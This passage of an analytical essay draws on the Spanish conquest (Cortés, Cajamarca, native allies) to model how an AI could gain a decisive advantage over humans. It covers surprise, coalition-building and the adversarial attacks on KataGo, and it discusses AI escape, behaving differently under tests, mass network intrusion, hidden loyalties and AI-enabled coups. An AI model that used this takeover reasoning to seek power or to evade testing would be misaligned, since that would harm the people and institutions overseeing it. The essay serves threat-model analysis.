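They also disagree about whether the Spaniards were bound to win. Restall thinks these expeditions could easily have failed, and Daniel complains that technological explanations make the conquest look inevitable when it wasn't. Townsend calls it inevitable, but she means that Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" would have won. She could still be right even if Cortés had failed in 1520, because ships would have let other Spaniards try again. Her claim therefore depends more on ships than on swords, and it is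 harder to test because we can't know what a second expedition would have faced.

### Why the Spaniards had better equipment

Diamond's account, which Townsend adopts, attributes the gap to Eurasia's head start in farming. Eurasia had better wild plants to farm, and because it runs east to west through similar climates, crops spread across it more easily than from north to south through the Americas. Horses had died out in the Americas about ten thousand years before Cortés, so nobody there could have bred them for war, however intelligent they were.

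Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, objects that China, India and the Ottoman Empire had the same crops, animals and early start. Farming might explain why Eurasians conquered the Americas, but it doesn't explain why those Eurasians were Europeans. His own answer is that European rulers fought each other constantly and learned from it. As he says in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". In its simplest form, his model works like this:

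1. Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, such as land, trade or glory. Going to war costs each of them a fixed amount b, for things like setting up an army and a tax system.
2. Each then buys an amount of military force, z₁ or z₂, at a cost of c₁ or c₂ per unit. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total force, so ruler 1 expects to gain:

$$P\,\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2} - c_1 z_1 - b$$

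3. If each ruler chooses the best reply to the other, the total force they buy is:

$$Z = z_1 + z_2 = \frac{P}{c_1 + c_2}$$

Valuable prizes and cheap mobilisation therefore lead to heavy spending.

4. Suppose ruler 2 has the higher costs. He'll fight only if he expects at least to break even, which requires:

$$\frac{P}{b} \ge \left(1 + \frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^2$$

Two equally strong rulers will fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one ruler is much stronger, the other gives way, and neither learns anything.

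5. Each unit of force also serves as a trial of some weapon or tactic, and both sides copy the best result. If the results are spread evenly between 0 and a limit a, the best one will on average be:

$$\frac{aZ}{Z+1}$$

More fighting brings the technology closer to the limit, in smaller and smaller steps. New knowledge can raise the limit.

6. The rulers or their heirs fight again with the improved weapons.

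The economist Dietrich Vollrath, in an extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, lists four conditions for this to work: frequent war, heavy spending on it, the use of gunpowder, and few barriers to new technology. On his reading, Europe met all four through historical accidents, while China often didn't. A favourable review of Hoffman's book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, notes that China collected little tax and had to defend itself against nomads, which left less money for navies.

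The model does not depend on how intelligent anyone is. Two equally intelligent regions could develop very differently because only one had closely matched rivals.

*Review of Hoffman* (Daudin 2016) objects that Hoffman's model has both rulers fighting for the same prize, while his narrative treats the prize's value as subjective and says European kings cared especially about glory. Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, which New York Journal of Books presents as the rival school of thought, makes a more basic challenge by denying that Europeans had a general military advantage overseas before the industrial age. Daniel Headrick's *Power over Peoples* gives Sharman some support. According to its reviewer in Connections, Headrick finds that simple technologies often beat complex ones, that other people easily copied a technological lead, and that Europeans spent three centuries in a stalemate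 in Asian waters.

Hoffman's model also fits Mexico imperfectly. He counts swords, armour and lances as part of gunpowder technology because armies used them alongside guns, but people had been making steel swords and riding horses into battle long before European rulers had guns. The model better explains the drill that Spanish infantry had learned in Italy.

### What an AI would start with

Cortés and his men hadn't invented any of their main weapons, and often couldn't have made them. During the siege they tried to build a catapult, a machine Europeans had used for well over a thousand years, but the stone went almost straight up and came down behind the marketplace. Indigenous witnesses remembered the Spaniards standing around the catapult and jabbing their fingers at each other. The Spaniards' weapons came from centuries of other people's work, which had not reached their opponents across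 the Atlantic.

Unlike the Spanish, who came from across an ocean with technology their opponents lacked, an AI would start with its opponents' technology, running on chips that people had made and electricity that people supplied. To get ahead, it would have to invent better technology, steal it or receive it from someone.

Greater intelligence would help most with inventing weapons, but Hoffman's model suggests that weapons also improve through use. An AI could test software millions of times at little cost, whereas new hardware needs factories and trials. Stealing a weapon wouldn't by itself put an AI ahead of the people it stole from, and the weapon would still need ammunition and repairs.

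The easiest way for AI to gain the lead may be for people to give it to them. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, whoever first puts superintelligent AI in charge of robot factories will gain enormous economic and military advantages, so there will be great pressure to do it. Similarly, people at Texcoco built Cortés a fleet because they wanted what it could do for them.

Kokotajlo replies that an AI might not need much of a lead. He imagines a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when it calculates that the bullet will hit. A soldier could hold it out from behind cover and wave it at the enemy. He thinks better steering for vehicles could also give a large military advantage.

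A simple model of combat shows when a small lead is enough. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War that if everyone on both sides can shoot at everyone else, side A wins when:

$$\alpha A^2 > \beta B^2$$

Here A and B are the numbers of soldiers on each side, and α and β are how fast each side's soldiers disable enemies. If the sides are equal in number but A's soldiers are 20% more effective, A destroys B and has about 41% of its force left. If A has a tenth as many soldiers, each must be more than 100 times as effective. In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, where only the front ranks can strike, a factor of 10 is enough, which may be part of why swords and armour helped a small Spanish force so much. Real armies retreat, hide and run out of supplies, so these figures are only rough guides.

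Small improvements could therefore decide a war between two human factions of similar size if one had AI advisers, but they wouldn't save an isolated AI with a handful of drones from a national army.

A small lead also has to last. A reader told Kokotajlo that a company had announced a rifle like the one he described back in 2013, and others argue that big jumps in technology are rare, so no AI project is likely to get far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) answers in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one agent achieve complete world domination. If AI speeds up research enough, a head start of a few months could be worth as much as decades once were. But the leader would have to keep its rivals from copying it during those months. A rival that gets hold of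 a program can copy it in minutes, whereas the Mexica had no way to breed horses or learn to make steel before the siege.

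## Surprise and how long it lasts

A method's strength is how well it works against an opponent who understands it, and its strangeness is how much better it works against one who doesn't. A steel sword cuts just as well when the other side knows about it, while an ambush works only if they don't. Most Spanish methods were somewhere in between. A cavalry charge, for example, was powerful against anyone without pikes, and more so against people who had never seen such a charge. Strength lasts until the other side finds better equipment or a counter, but strangeness begins to fade as soon as someone survives the first encounter and describes it.

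### Cajamarca

Of everything the Spaniards did, the seizure of Atahualpa depended most on their strangeness to the Inca. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) argues that the seizure wasn't a battle. Pizarro and Atahualpa had exchanged messages throughout the Spaniards' march into the highlands, and Pizarro broke off these negotiations by attacking.

On the day the Spaniards arrived, Pizarro sent horsemen to Atahualpa's camp, a few miles outside the town. They brought gifts and offered to fight his enemies for him. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which for an Inca ruler was a sign that the strangers were now his subjects. He agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. Meanwhile, the Spaniards in the town were putting their guns on a platform in the square and hiding riders in the buildings around it.

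Atahualpa came to confirm the relationship in public. He rode in a litter behind unarmed attendants, who sang as they cleared stones and grass from the causeway. Most of his veterans were still in camp, waiting their turn to join the procession. When he reached the square and saw nobody, he thought the Spaniards might have run away, but his men searched the buildings and found them hiding. Even then he stayed, ordered them out, and demanded compensation for what they had stolen and the people they had killed on the way. A friar came out with a religious book, Atahualpa rejected it, and Pizarro gave the signal to attack.

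Atahualpa had good reasons to feel safe. His envoy had reported that the strangers were few and disorganised, and the Spaniards hiding in buildings looked frightened, as they in fact were. Horses weren't entirely new to him. Peña (2014), in *[G]ente es esta de que no se puede tomar entendimiento*, studies the chroniclers' accounts of how Hernando de Soto showed off his horse in front of Atahualpa the day before. In the best-known version, Soto rode so close that the horse's breath stirred the fringe on Atahualpa's forehead, but Atahualpa didn't move. He had not, however, seen sixty horses charge into a trapped crowd.

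Above all, an attack would have looked suicidal, because tens of thousands of soldiers were camped nearby and the Spaniards had no quick way back to the coast. It made sense only if the army would do nothing while strangers held its ruler, and nobody in Peru had any reason to expect that. In Spain, however, holding a ruler captive to win concessions was a familiar idea. Covey points out that Spanish forces captured the king of France in 1525, that the pope surrendered to Habsburg soldiers in 1527, and that both went free after making concessions and payments.

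Atahualpa may have been planning treachery too. Spanish chroniclers reported that he meant to keep a few useful men, including a horseman, a weaponsmith and a barber, and kill the rest. They had an obvious motive for reporting this, but in an Inca account dictated decades later by Atahualpa's nephew Titu Cusi, Atahualpa's followers brought knives and lassos for hunting llamas. If they had come to round up the Spaniards, Atahualpa's mistake was to think that only he was setting a trap.

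Once the crowd was inside the square, steel and horses would have killed a great many people, even if the Incas had understood both well. But they entered the square because the plan was unfamiliar to them. An Inca ruler who had heard what Cortés said he did to Moctezuma could have stayed in camp, and the plan would have failed.

The ambush gave the Spaniards a hostage, a fortune, and several months in which few people dared attack them and more Spaniards arrived. But as Covey also stresses, it didn't conquer the empire. The Incas still had armies, and they had learned how much the Spaniards wanted gold. In 1536 the ruler Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had put on the throne and then mistreated, got permission to leave Cuzco by promising to fetch a golden statue, and he returned with an army.

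### What the survivors learned

The Mexica learned quickly, though usually after a defeat. Warriors who had seen cannon fire stopped advancing in a straight line and threw themselves to the ground when a gun was about to fire. They strewed boulders across open squares so that horses couldn't gallop, drove stakes into the lake bed to catch the brigantines, and tied captured Spanish swords to long poles. They made captured crossbowmen teach them to shoot. Late in the siege they pretended to retreat, drew Cortés's men across a badly filled gap in a causeway, and then turned on them. They captured dozens of Spaniards and nearly captured Cortés. But they never learned to hold a line of pikes against cavalry.

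The Incas had longer to adapt. During the siege of Cuzco, from May 1536 to March 1537, they slung red-hot stones into the thatched roofs and threw weighted cords that tangled horses' legs. Goss (2017) treats horses as central to the tactics of these later battles. At Ollantaytambo, Manco diverted a river to flood the plain under the Spanish cavalry, and Spaniards saw him on horseback, directing his men. Dyck says Covey's book on the Incas gives examples of them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

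The Mexica and the Incas still lost, so strangeness can't have been the Spaniards' only advantage. Horses remained dangerous on open ground even to people who understood them, and allies, ships and epidemics also helped the Spaniards.

Learning made more difference in longer wars. The Mapuche in Chile had no capital for the Spaniards to seize. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had spent years as a groom to the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia, knew that horses tire. In December 1553 he sent successive groups of fresh warriors against Valdivia's cavalry until it was exhausted, and Valdivia and all of his fifty or so Spaniards died. Within a few decades the Mapuche had their own cavalry. After a rising that began in 1598, the Spaniards lost all seven of their mainland towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a frontier. Most of the territory stayed independent until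 the Chilean army occupied it in the later nineteenth century. Tactics don't explain all of this, because Spain also had less reason to fight for southern Chile than for the silver of Peru.

*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a non-historian, makes a similar comparison between New Zealand and Australia. It notes that the Māori got firearms through trade, built sophisticated forts and several times held off larger British forces. They still lost most of their land, but kept more of it than Aboriginal Australians did, along with some legal recognition. The essay concludes that locals fared especially badly where the newcomers came to conquer or settle from the start, because the locals had little time to learn before they had to fight.

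### A model of fading surprise

A simple model shows when strangeness can decide a war. Suppose each encounter moves the balance in the newcomer's favour by:

$$a_k = s + n\,r^{\,k-1}$$

Here k is the number of the encounter, s is the strength of the newcomer's methods once the other side understands them, n is the extra effect of strangeness the first time, and r is the share of the strangeness left after each encounter. If s is negative, the newcomer would lose to an opponent who knew what was coming. After K encounters, the newcomer's lead is:

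$$L(K) = sK + n\,\frac{1-r^K}{1-r}$$

The war ends when either side is ahead by W. In the table below, n is always 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Strength once familiar (s) | Strangeness left after each encounter (r) | Lead that ends the war (W) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 8 | The newcomer wins at the first encounter |
| −1 | 0.5 | 20 | The newcomer's lead peaks at 14.75 after four encounters, is gone after about 20, and the newcomer loses after about 40 |
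| −1 | 0.8 | 20 | The newcomer wins at the third encounter |
| +1 | 0.5 | 20 | The newcomer wins at the third encounter, and would have won at the twentieth without any strangeness |

Strangeness can contribute at most n/(1 − r) in total. If n is 10, that is 20 when r is 0.5 and 50 when r is 0.8. A newcomer with weaker methods therefore has to win early, which it can do if the opponent learns slowly or if a small lead is enough to end the war. A newcomer with stronger methods wins with or without surprise, though surprise makes the win quicker.

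Cajamarca nearly fits the first row, because so much of the empire's obedience depended on one man. But the sieges of 1536 suggest that the lead Pizarro gained there wasn't quite enough. The Mapuche didn't depend on a single ruler in this way, so W was large, and they had decades to learn. The last row seems to fit Mexico best. The Mexica reduced r about as fast as anyone could have, but s stayed positive on open ground.

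The model leaves out several things. Learning takes time as well as encounters, and survivors have to reach people who will listen. The newcomers also learn, and they can introduce something new, as Cortés did when he launched the brigantines two years into the war. That resets n to a high value.

### A warning in advance

People can also become less ignorant before the first encounter, which makes n smaller from the start. Japan's rulers, for example, had followed the Opium War from a distance, and the lord of Saga was already casting iron cannon from a Dutch manual when Perry's warships arrived in July 1853. Perry delivered his demands and left, promising to return for an answer. The government used the months before his return to build gun batteries off Edo (now Tokyo) and to lift its old ban on building ocean-going ships. By 1855 it had a naval school with Dutch instructors.

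Japan still lost its first fights. A British squadron bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and ships from four countries destroyed the shore batteries of the Chōshū domain a year later. Neither defeat came close to ending Japan's independence. Satsuma and Chōshū bought Western weapons and overthrew the shogun's government in 1868. They then began rebuilding the country on Western lines, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

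The warning didn't save the rulers who received it, and it wasn't enough on its own. China had an even clearer warning in its own defeat of 1842, but it reformed more slowly and lost again in 1860, this time to Britain and France. Japan also had about fifteen years between Perry's arrival and its change of government. An invader who wanted to take the country might not have allowed it that much time.

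### Weak programs that beat strong ones

In the conquest, the Spanish had both unfamiliar methods and better weapons. Experiments with the board game Go separate the effect of unfamiliar methods from that of greater strength. Go players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against copies of itself and is far better than any human in normal play.

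Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go AI. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses, and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. Their first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo lost none of 1,000 games to it.

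The team then trained a new attacker against the patched version and found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move.

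The attacker is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single scale of ability can describe all three results.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026, apparently by ordinary good play.

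KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings, and the original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. When they retrained the old attacker, it used a variant of the same trick, and its win rate recovered from 0% to as much as 92%.

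| Defence | New attack | Positions examined by the defender per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Giving away two stones at a bad moment | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
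| The same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the second row, KataGo gives the stones away for no good reason. To a person, the rings look much alike and are about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs seem to have learned particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself never faces an opponent with a different style.

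Some results are more encouraging for the defender. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined two types of network and cut the ring attack's success from 70% to 24% in 24 set openings. But the paper tested the new network against the existing attacker, not one retrained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar gap in a card game, where programs closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, although each defence had only one such test.

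Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone can be sure Stockfish will beat a human. People were just as sure about KataGo in Go, and they were wrong. This weakens the inference from "much better in general" to "certain to win", because a stronger player can have a blind spot that a weaker one exploits. But it doesn't suggest that people would find such a blind spot in time. KataGo had been public for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work. Finding the ring attack took the equivalent of over 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, spread over many machines, and a version of KataGo that didn't change during the search.

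In the model, a frozen program has an r of 1, because the same surprise works on it as well the thousandth time as the first. People don't stay equally easy to surprise. An AI looking for human blind spots could practise on many people, but they would change and talk to each other. People can also sometimes learn from an abler opponent's strange moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against centuries of conventional wisdom. Go players studied it, and ideas from such programs have since changed how experts play.

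### Who studies whom

Nobody in Tenochtitlan had met a Spaniard before the first expeditions reached the coast. Moctezuma's painters could draw only what they saw on the beach, and the first Spaniards to reach the city arrived with an army. AI developers, by contrast, build the systems and can study them before the systems have any power. They can run a frozen copy through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and can examine the network's inner workings as it runs. By this comparison, people are in the position of Wang's team and the AI is in KataGo's.

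But language models are also trained on histories of war and politics, and on papers about how researchers test AI. A test is much less useful if the system recognises it and behaves differently. Access to a system also doesn't guarantee understanding, since people had access to KataGo for three years before its weakness was found. Even with full knowledge, people might not know what to do. The essay on colonization conflicts points out that five centuries later, it is still hard to say what Moctezuma's best policy would have been.

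A system may also surprise people who haven't studied it. Most of the world learned what OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model could do when the company posted its manuscripts. If such a model escaped or its owner misused it, governments and other companies would be encountering it for the first time and would depend on its developer for a warning, as Japan depended on the Dutch. Publishing what a system can do, or letting outsiders test it early, would make them less surprised.

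A fast attack could leave defenders too little time to benefit much from what they learn. The Mexica had about ten months between driving the Spaniards out and the start of the siege. If an AI broke into a thousand computer networks in one night, it would gain the experience of a thousand attacks before any victim could pass on a lesson to the others. An AI might also invent a new method each time, so that people were always preparing for the previous one. Defenders with their own AI could also learn faster, and a software fix can reach millions of machines within hours, but laws, habits and factories take longer to change.

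The damage from the first surprise depends on W, which people can influence without knowing what the surprise will be. If everyone obeys orders that come through one official or one computer system, an attacker only needs to capture that official or system, and having soldiers camped outside won't help.

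## Native allies

By the spring of 1521, people around Tenochtitlan had known the Spaniards for well over a year, and many had decided to fight on the Spanish side. Cortés mustered 904 Spaniards on 28 April. Nearly everyone else in his army, and most of the people who fed it and carried its supplies, came from Mexico.

### The size of the army

Nobody counted the allies, so estimates vary widely. Ríos Saloma (2021), in *El sitio de México-Tenochtitlan desde la perspectiva castellana*, follows Bernal Díaz, who wrote that each of the three land divisions had about 8,000 indigenous warriors, from Tlaxcala, Chalco and Huexotzinco. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives a figure of 80,000 allies. Restall's blog post for Oxford University Press, *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, says Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers, which implies about 90,000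 allies or more.

| Estimate | Allies | Spaniards as a share of the army, if there were 904 |
|---|---|---|
| Díaz, for the three land divisions | about 24,000 | 3.6% |
| New World Encyclopedia | 80,000 | 1.1% |
| Restall | at least 90,000 (implied) | under 1% |
| Kokotajlo's upper figure | 200,000 | 0.45% |

Part of the disagreement comes from boasting. In his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés says that when he marched inland in August 1519, he left 50,000 loyal warriors in the province of Cempoala, a Totonac city near the coast. According to a 2007 article on HistoryNet, about 50 Totonac warriors went with him. Later, Spaniards who wanted rewards from the king played down the allies' numbers. The Tlaxcalans sent their own version, in which they saved Cortés during the siege, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*.

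Even by Díaz's low count, the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by more than 25 to one. Restall adds that most of those attacking the empire had been its subjects until recently.

The allies also did most of the support work. In his third letter, excerpted in Fitch (2004), Cortés describes more than ten thousand of them spending a day filling gaps in the road into the city while others fought. The anthropologist Eric Wolf, quoted in *The Abandonment of the Amerindian allies and the new plan*, says they manned the canoes that covered the brigantines, supplied and cooked the army's food, and policed the towns it had taken.

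### What the allies wanted

Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four small kingdoms that had been at war with the Mexica for nearly sixty years. According to HistoryNet, the Mexica hadn't conquered it because their armies could carry only enough food to go about 36 miles, fight for a day and get home. That was enough to defeat a city-state, but a confederacy could retreat into its own territory, where the attackers would have nothing to eat. So the Mexica surrounded Tlaxcala and took away its allies one at a time. By 1519 it was perhaps twenty years from defeat.

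When Cortés arrived with about 300 Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him for several days. About fifty Spaniards died, most of the others were wounded, and they were running out of food and ammunition. The anthropologist Ross Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, thinks the Spaniards would inevitably have lost if the fighting had continued, but the rulers of Tlaxcala decided to make peace.

Hassig looks to Tlaxcala's internal politics to explain why it stopped fighting the Spanish. Two of its four kingdoms held most of the power. Maxixcatl ruled the one with the main market, and Xicotencatl, the heir to the other, commanded the army. A victory over the Spanish would have raised Xicotencatl's standing, so Maxixcatl had a motive to end the war. Xicotencatl ignored four orders to stop fighting and gave in only when one kingdom's troops and those of Huexotzinco, an outside ally, went home.

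HistoryNet adds a military reason for Tlaxcala to ally with the Spaniards. Armies in central Mexico usually won by breaking through the enemy's line, which was hard to do when both sides had the same weapons. The Tlaxcalans had just watched Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own ranks. The Spaniards were too few to exploit the gaps they opened, but Tlaxcala had tens of thousands of warriors who could. Tlaxcala could use the Spaniards as shock troops, and the article calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory "for which the Spaniards took credit". This account of the rulers' thinking is a reconstruction, because no Tlaxcalan record of their debate survives from the time. Hassig notes that the only first-hand accounts are Spanish and that most were written years later.

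According to later testimony reported by the historian Charles Gibson, Tlaxcala's conditions for continuing the alliance were freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring provinces. The Totonacs wanted to stop paying tribute to the Mexica. In Texcoco, one of the three cities that ruled the empire, a prince named Ixtlilxochitl was competing with his brother Coanacoch for power, and the Spaniards gave him a way to win. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* calls Texcoco's cooperation key because Cortés needed its shore to launch his fleet.

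None of the native allies expected to become subjects of Spain. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that a dominant city in Mesoamerica taxed other cities but left their rulers, religion and economies largely alone. Spain was beginning to impose much more direct control. The Tlaxcalans thought they were helping to replace one overlord with another, presumably weaker and more grateful, or to become the overlord themselves.

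### Allies in the Andes

Pizarro had almost no local help at Cajamarca but a great deal afterwards. The Inca empire was only about a century old, and the civil war between Atahualpa and his brother Huascar had left many of its peoples with fresh grievances. The Cañari, in what is now Ecuador, had backed Huascar, and Atahualpa had killed large numbers of them for it. They fought beside the Spaniards for years, as did many Chachapoya from the northern highlands. Huascar's supporters in Cuzco, the capital, at first welcomed the Spaniards for getting rid of Atahualpa. One of these supporters was Manco, who later besieged the Spaniards.

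The best evidence comes from the Huanca of the Jauja valley, who kept accounts. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published them in *Los huancas, aliados de la conquista* (1971). In petitions to Spanish courts around 1560, Huanca lords read out from knotted cords what they had supplied to the Spaniards since 1533, including porters, warriors, maize, llamas and sandals. They wanted compensation, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but the cords distinguished items the Spaniards had stolen from those the Huanca had given.

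When Manco rebelled in 1536, about 190 Spaniards were in Cuzco, and local fighters helped them hold it. A force from Huaylas, whose ruler was the grandmother of Pizarro's children, came to help the defenders of Lima. Even the Inca royal family split, and Manco's brother Paullu later led thousands of warriors on the Spanish side. Dyck reports that Covey's history also describes Andean and Afro-Peruvian soldiers fighting on several sides of the Spaniards' wars with one another.

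### Who was using whom

The traditional explanation is that Cortés manipulated the local rulers. The best example comes from the Totonac coast in 1519. According to Spanish accounts, Cortés persuaded Totonac leaders to arrest five Mexica tribute collectors, then secretly freed two of them and sent them to Moctezuma with a friendly message. The Totonacs were now rebels who needed Cortés's protection, and Moctezuma had some reason to think Cortés was on his side.

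That was cunning, though our only sources for it are people who enjoyed telling such stories. But cunning doesn't explain Tlaxcala, where Cortés was losing and the Tlaxcalans chose to stop fighting. For manipulation to explain the alliances in general, Cortés would have had to understand Mexican politics better than people who had lived by it all their lives, while relying on two interpreters.

According to Hassig and HistoryNet, local rulers were using Cortés rather than the other way around. Restall goes further in his later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. Cañizares-Esguerra's review, which has the same title, says the book challenges the assumption in every existing history that Cortés led the conquest at all. Another review, on HistoryNet, quotes Restall calling him "a mediocre captain". If this is right, the indigenous side had most of the diplomatic skill, at least until Tenochtitlan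 fell.

Ríos Saloma, however, argues that the siege of Tenochtitlan followed a Castilian plan. Christian armies in Spain had long preferred to cut off a city's food and water and wait for it to surrender, and Cortés began by subduing the lakeside towns and breaking the aqueduct. But he had hoped to take the city intact, and his allies helped to level it. So the Spaniards supplied much of the strategy but did not fully control the army.

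Townsend's explanation depends less on anyone's skill. *Burying the White Gods* argues that Spanish arms made alliance the safer choice. While at war with Tlaxcala, Cortés burned more than ten of its villages, one with over three thousand houses, when no warriors were there to defend them. He wrote that the Tlaxcalans preferred becoming vassals to seeing their houses destroyed and their families killed. After fleeing Tenochtitlan, he again attacked unfriendly towns, and most asked for peace. The Mexica offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal, but this was worth little to a town that expected Spanish horsemen to attack the next morning.

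Cortés's account of why people submitted is suspect, because he needed willing vassals for legal reasons. He had less reason to invent attacks on undefended villages. Carballo also describes indigenous evidence of the violence. The Huamantla Map, which Otomi people on Tlaxcala's northern frontier painted later in the century, shows Spaniards on horseback beheading locals at their first meeting. An official Tlaxcalan history shows that meeting as a gift of turkeys, but it was made when Tlaxcala was trying to convince the king that it had always been loyal.

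The Spanish defeat on 30 June 1521, after the Mexica feigned a retreat on the causeway, helps to test these explanations. Cortés admits to losing 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand allies, while Restall says the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards. Tens of thousands of allies went home, then came back in July, once the defenders had retreated to one corner of the island. Hassig says that support in Mesoamerica commonly rose and fell with the fighting, and that nobody punished those who left.

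The June defeat counts against manipulation, because rulers who simply believed Cortés's promises would have had no new reason to leave after one lost battle. It doesn't show whether Hassig's explanation or Townsend's is right, since rulers weighing his chances would leave and return whether they hoped to gain from his victory or feared what he would do if they stayed out. Both explanations are probably true of different allies. Tlaxcala had a real choice in 1519 and a lot to gain. Xochimilco joined in the middle of the siege and asked Cortés to pardon the delay, which looks more like fear.

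The Spaniards had to be useful for Hassig's explanation to work and dangerous for Townsend's, but neither explanation requires them to have been unusually clever. Cortés had to notice that the Mexica had enemies, but those enemies had good reason to tell him.

### How a coalition grows

Kokotajlo had reached a similar view of conquest by June 2020. In his talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror convinces people to obey, partly by beating rivals and partly by looking like a better leader to rally around than the other claimants. The conqueror does not have to defeat every rival at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight.

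Noticonquista (2020), a Mexican university's history site, follows Hassig in arguing that Mexica power depended on how strong others believed it to be, and that the Mexica put on regular displays of force to maintain that belief. If a town left the empire without being punished, other towns would have been less afraid to leave.

A small example shows what determines how far such a process goes. Suppose a region has a total military strength of 80, divided among several states. A newcomer arrives with strength F. It can beat any state weaker than its coalition, and half of a beaten state's strength then joins it. If S is the combined strength of all the states it beats, the coalition ends up with:

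$$C = F + \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

The newcomer always attacks the weakest state first. All the numbers are invented.

| Newcomer's strength | How the region is divided | Final strength of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 states of 4 | 45 |
| 10 | 20 states of 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 states of 4 and one of 40 | 25, too weak to attack the last state |
| 10 | 10 states of 4 and one of 40 | 30, too weak to attack the last state |
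| 5 | 8 states of 10 | 5, because it can't win its first battle |
| 11 | 8 states of 10 | 51 |

Doubling the newcomer's strength in the first two rows adds only 5 to the result. If the region had 40 states of strength 4, a newcomer with strength 5 would finish with 85. Ability matters a great deal for winning the first battle, as the last two rows show, but after that the number of states the newcomer can defeat one at a time matters much more. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk made the same point by comparing conquest with an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the population explains more about the outcome than the size of the advantage. The reader also thought that if the world were a thousand times bigger, its richest people would be about a thousand times richer without being any more able.

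Cortés gathered an enormous army because Mexico had many states that resented one another, and a less able commander might have gathered one nearly as large. It is therefore a mistake to infer a conqueror's ability from the size of the conquest.

The example also treats the coalition as the newcomer's own. In the first row, the newcomer supplies 5 of the 45 units of strength, and its allies could leave, as allies of Cortés did in June 1521, or get rid of it. The Spaniards were about 1% of the army and still came to rule. Their allies had no agreed leader of their own and had old reasons to distrust one another, but each already had an arrangement with Cortés. More Spaniards kept arriving by sea, while epidemics killed people on every indigenous side.

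### Who would side with an AI

A person could knowingly side with an AI, or side with a human leader who relies on one. In the war between human factions that Kokotajlo describes, the AI advisers would resemble the Spaniards in Tlaxcala's plan, because in both cases the hosts expect to control outsiders who can break an enemy line.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, examine how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Their starting point is that coups have always needed human help. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep working, and when enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that can do their jobs would remove this check. The report describes three ways it could happen:

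- A head of state or a company's leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. An army of such systems wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd.
- Someone inside a developer could build in a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, especially if one project is well ahead.

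The report recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and that more than one group have access to the strongest capabilities. It also recommends that armies avoid depending on one developer's systems.

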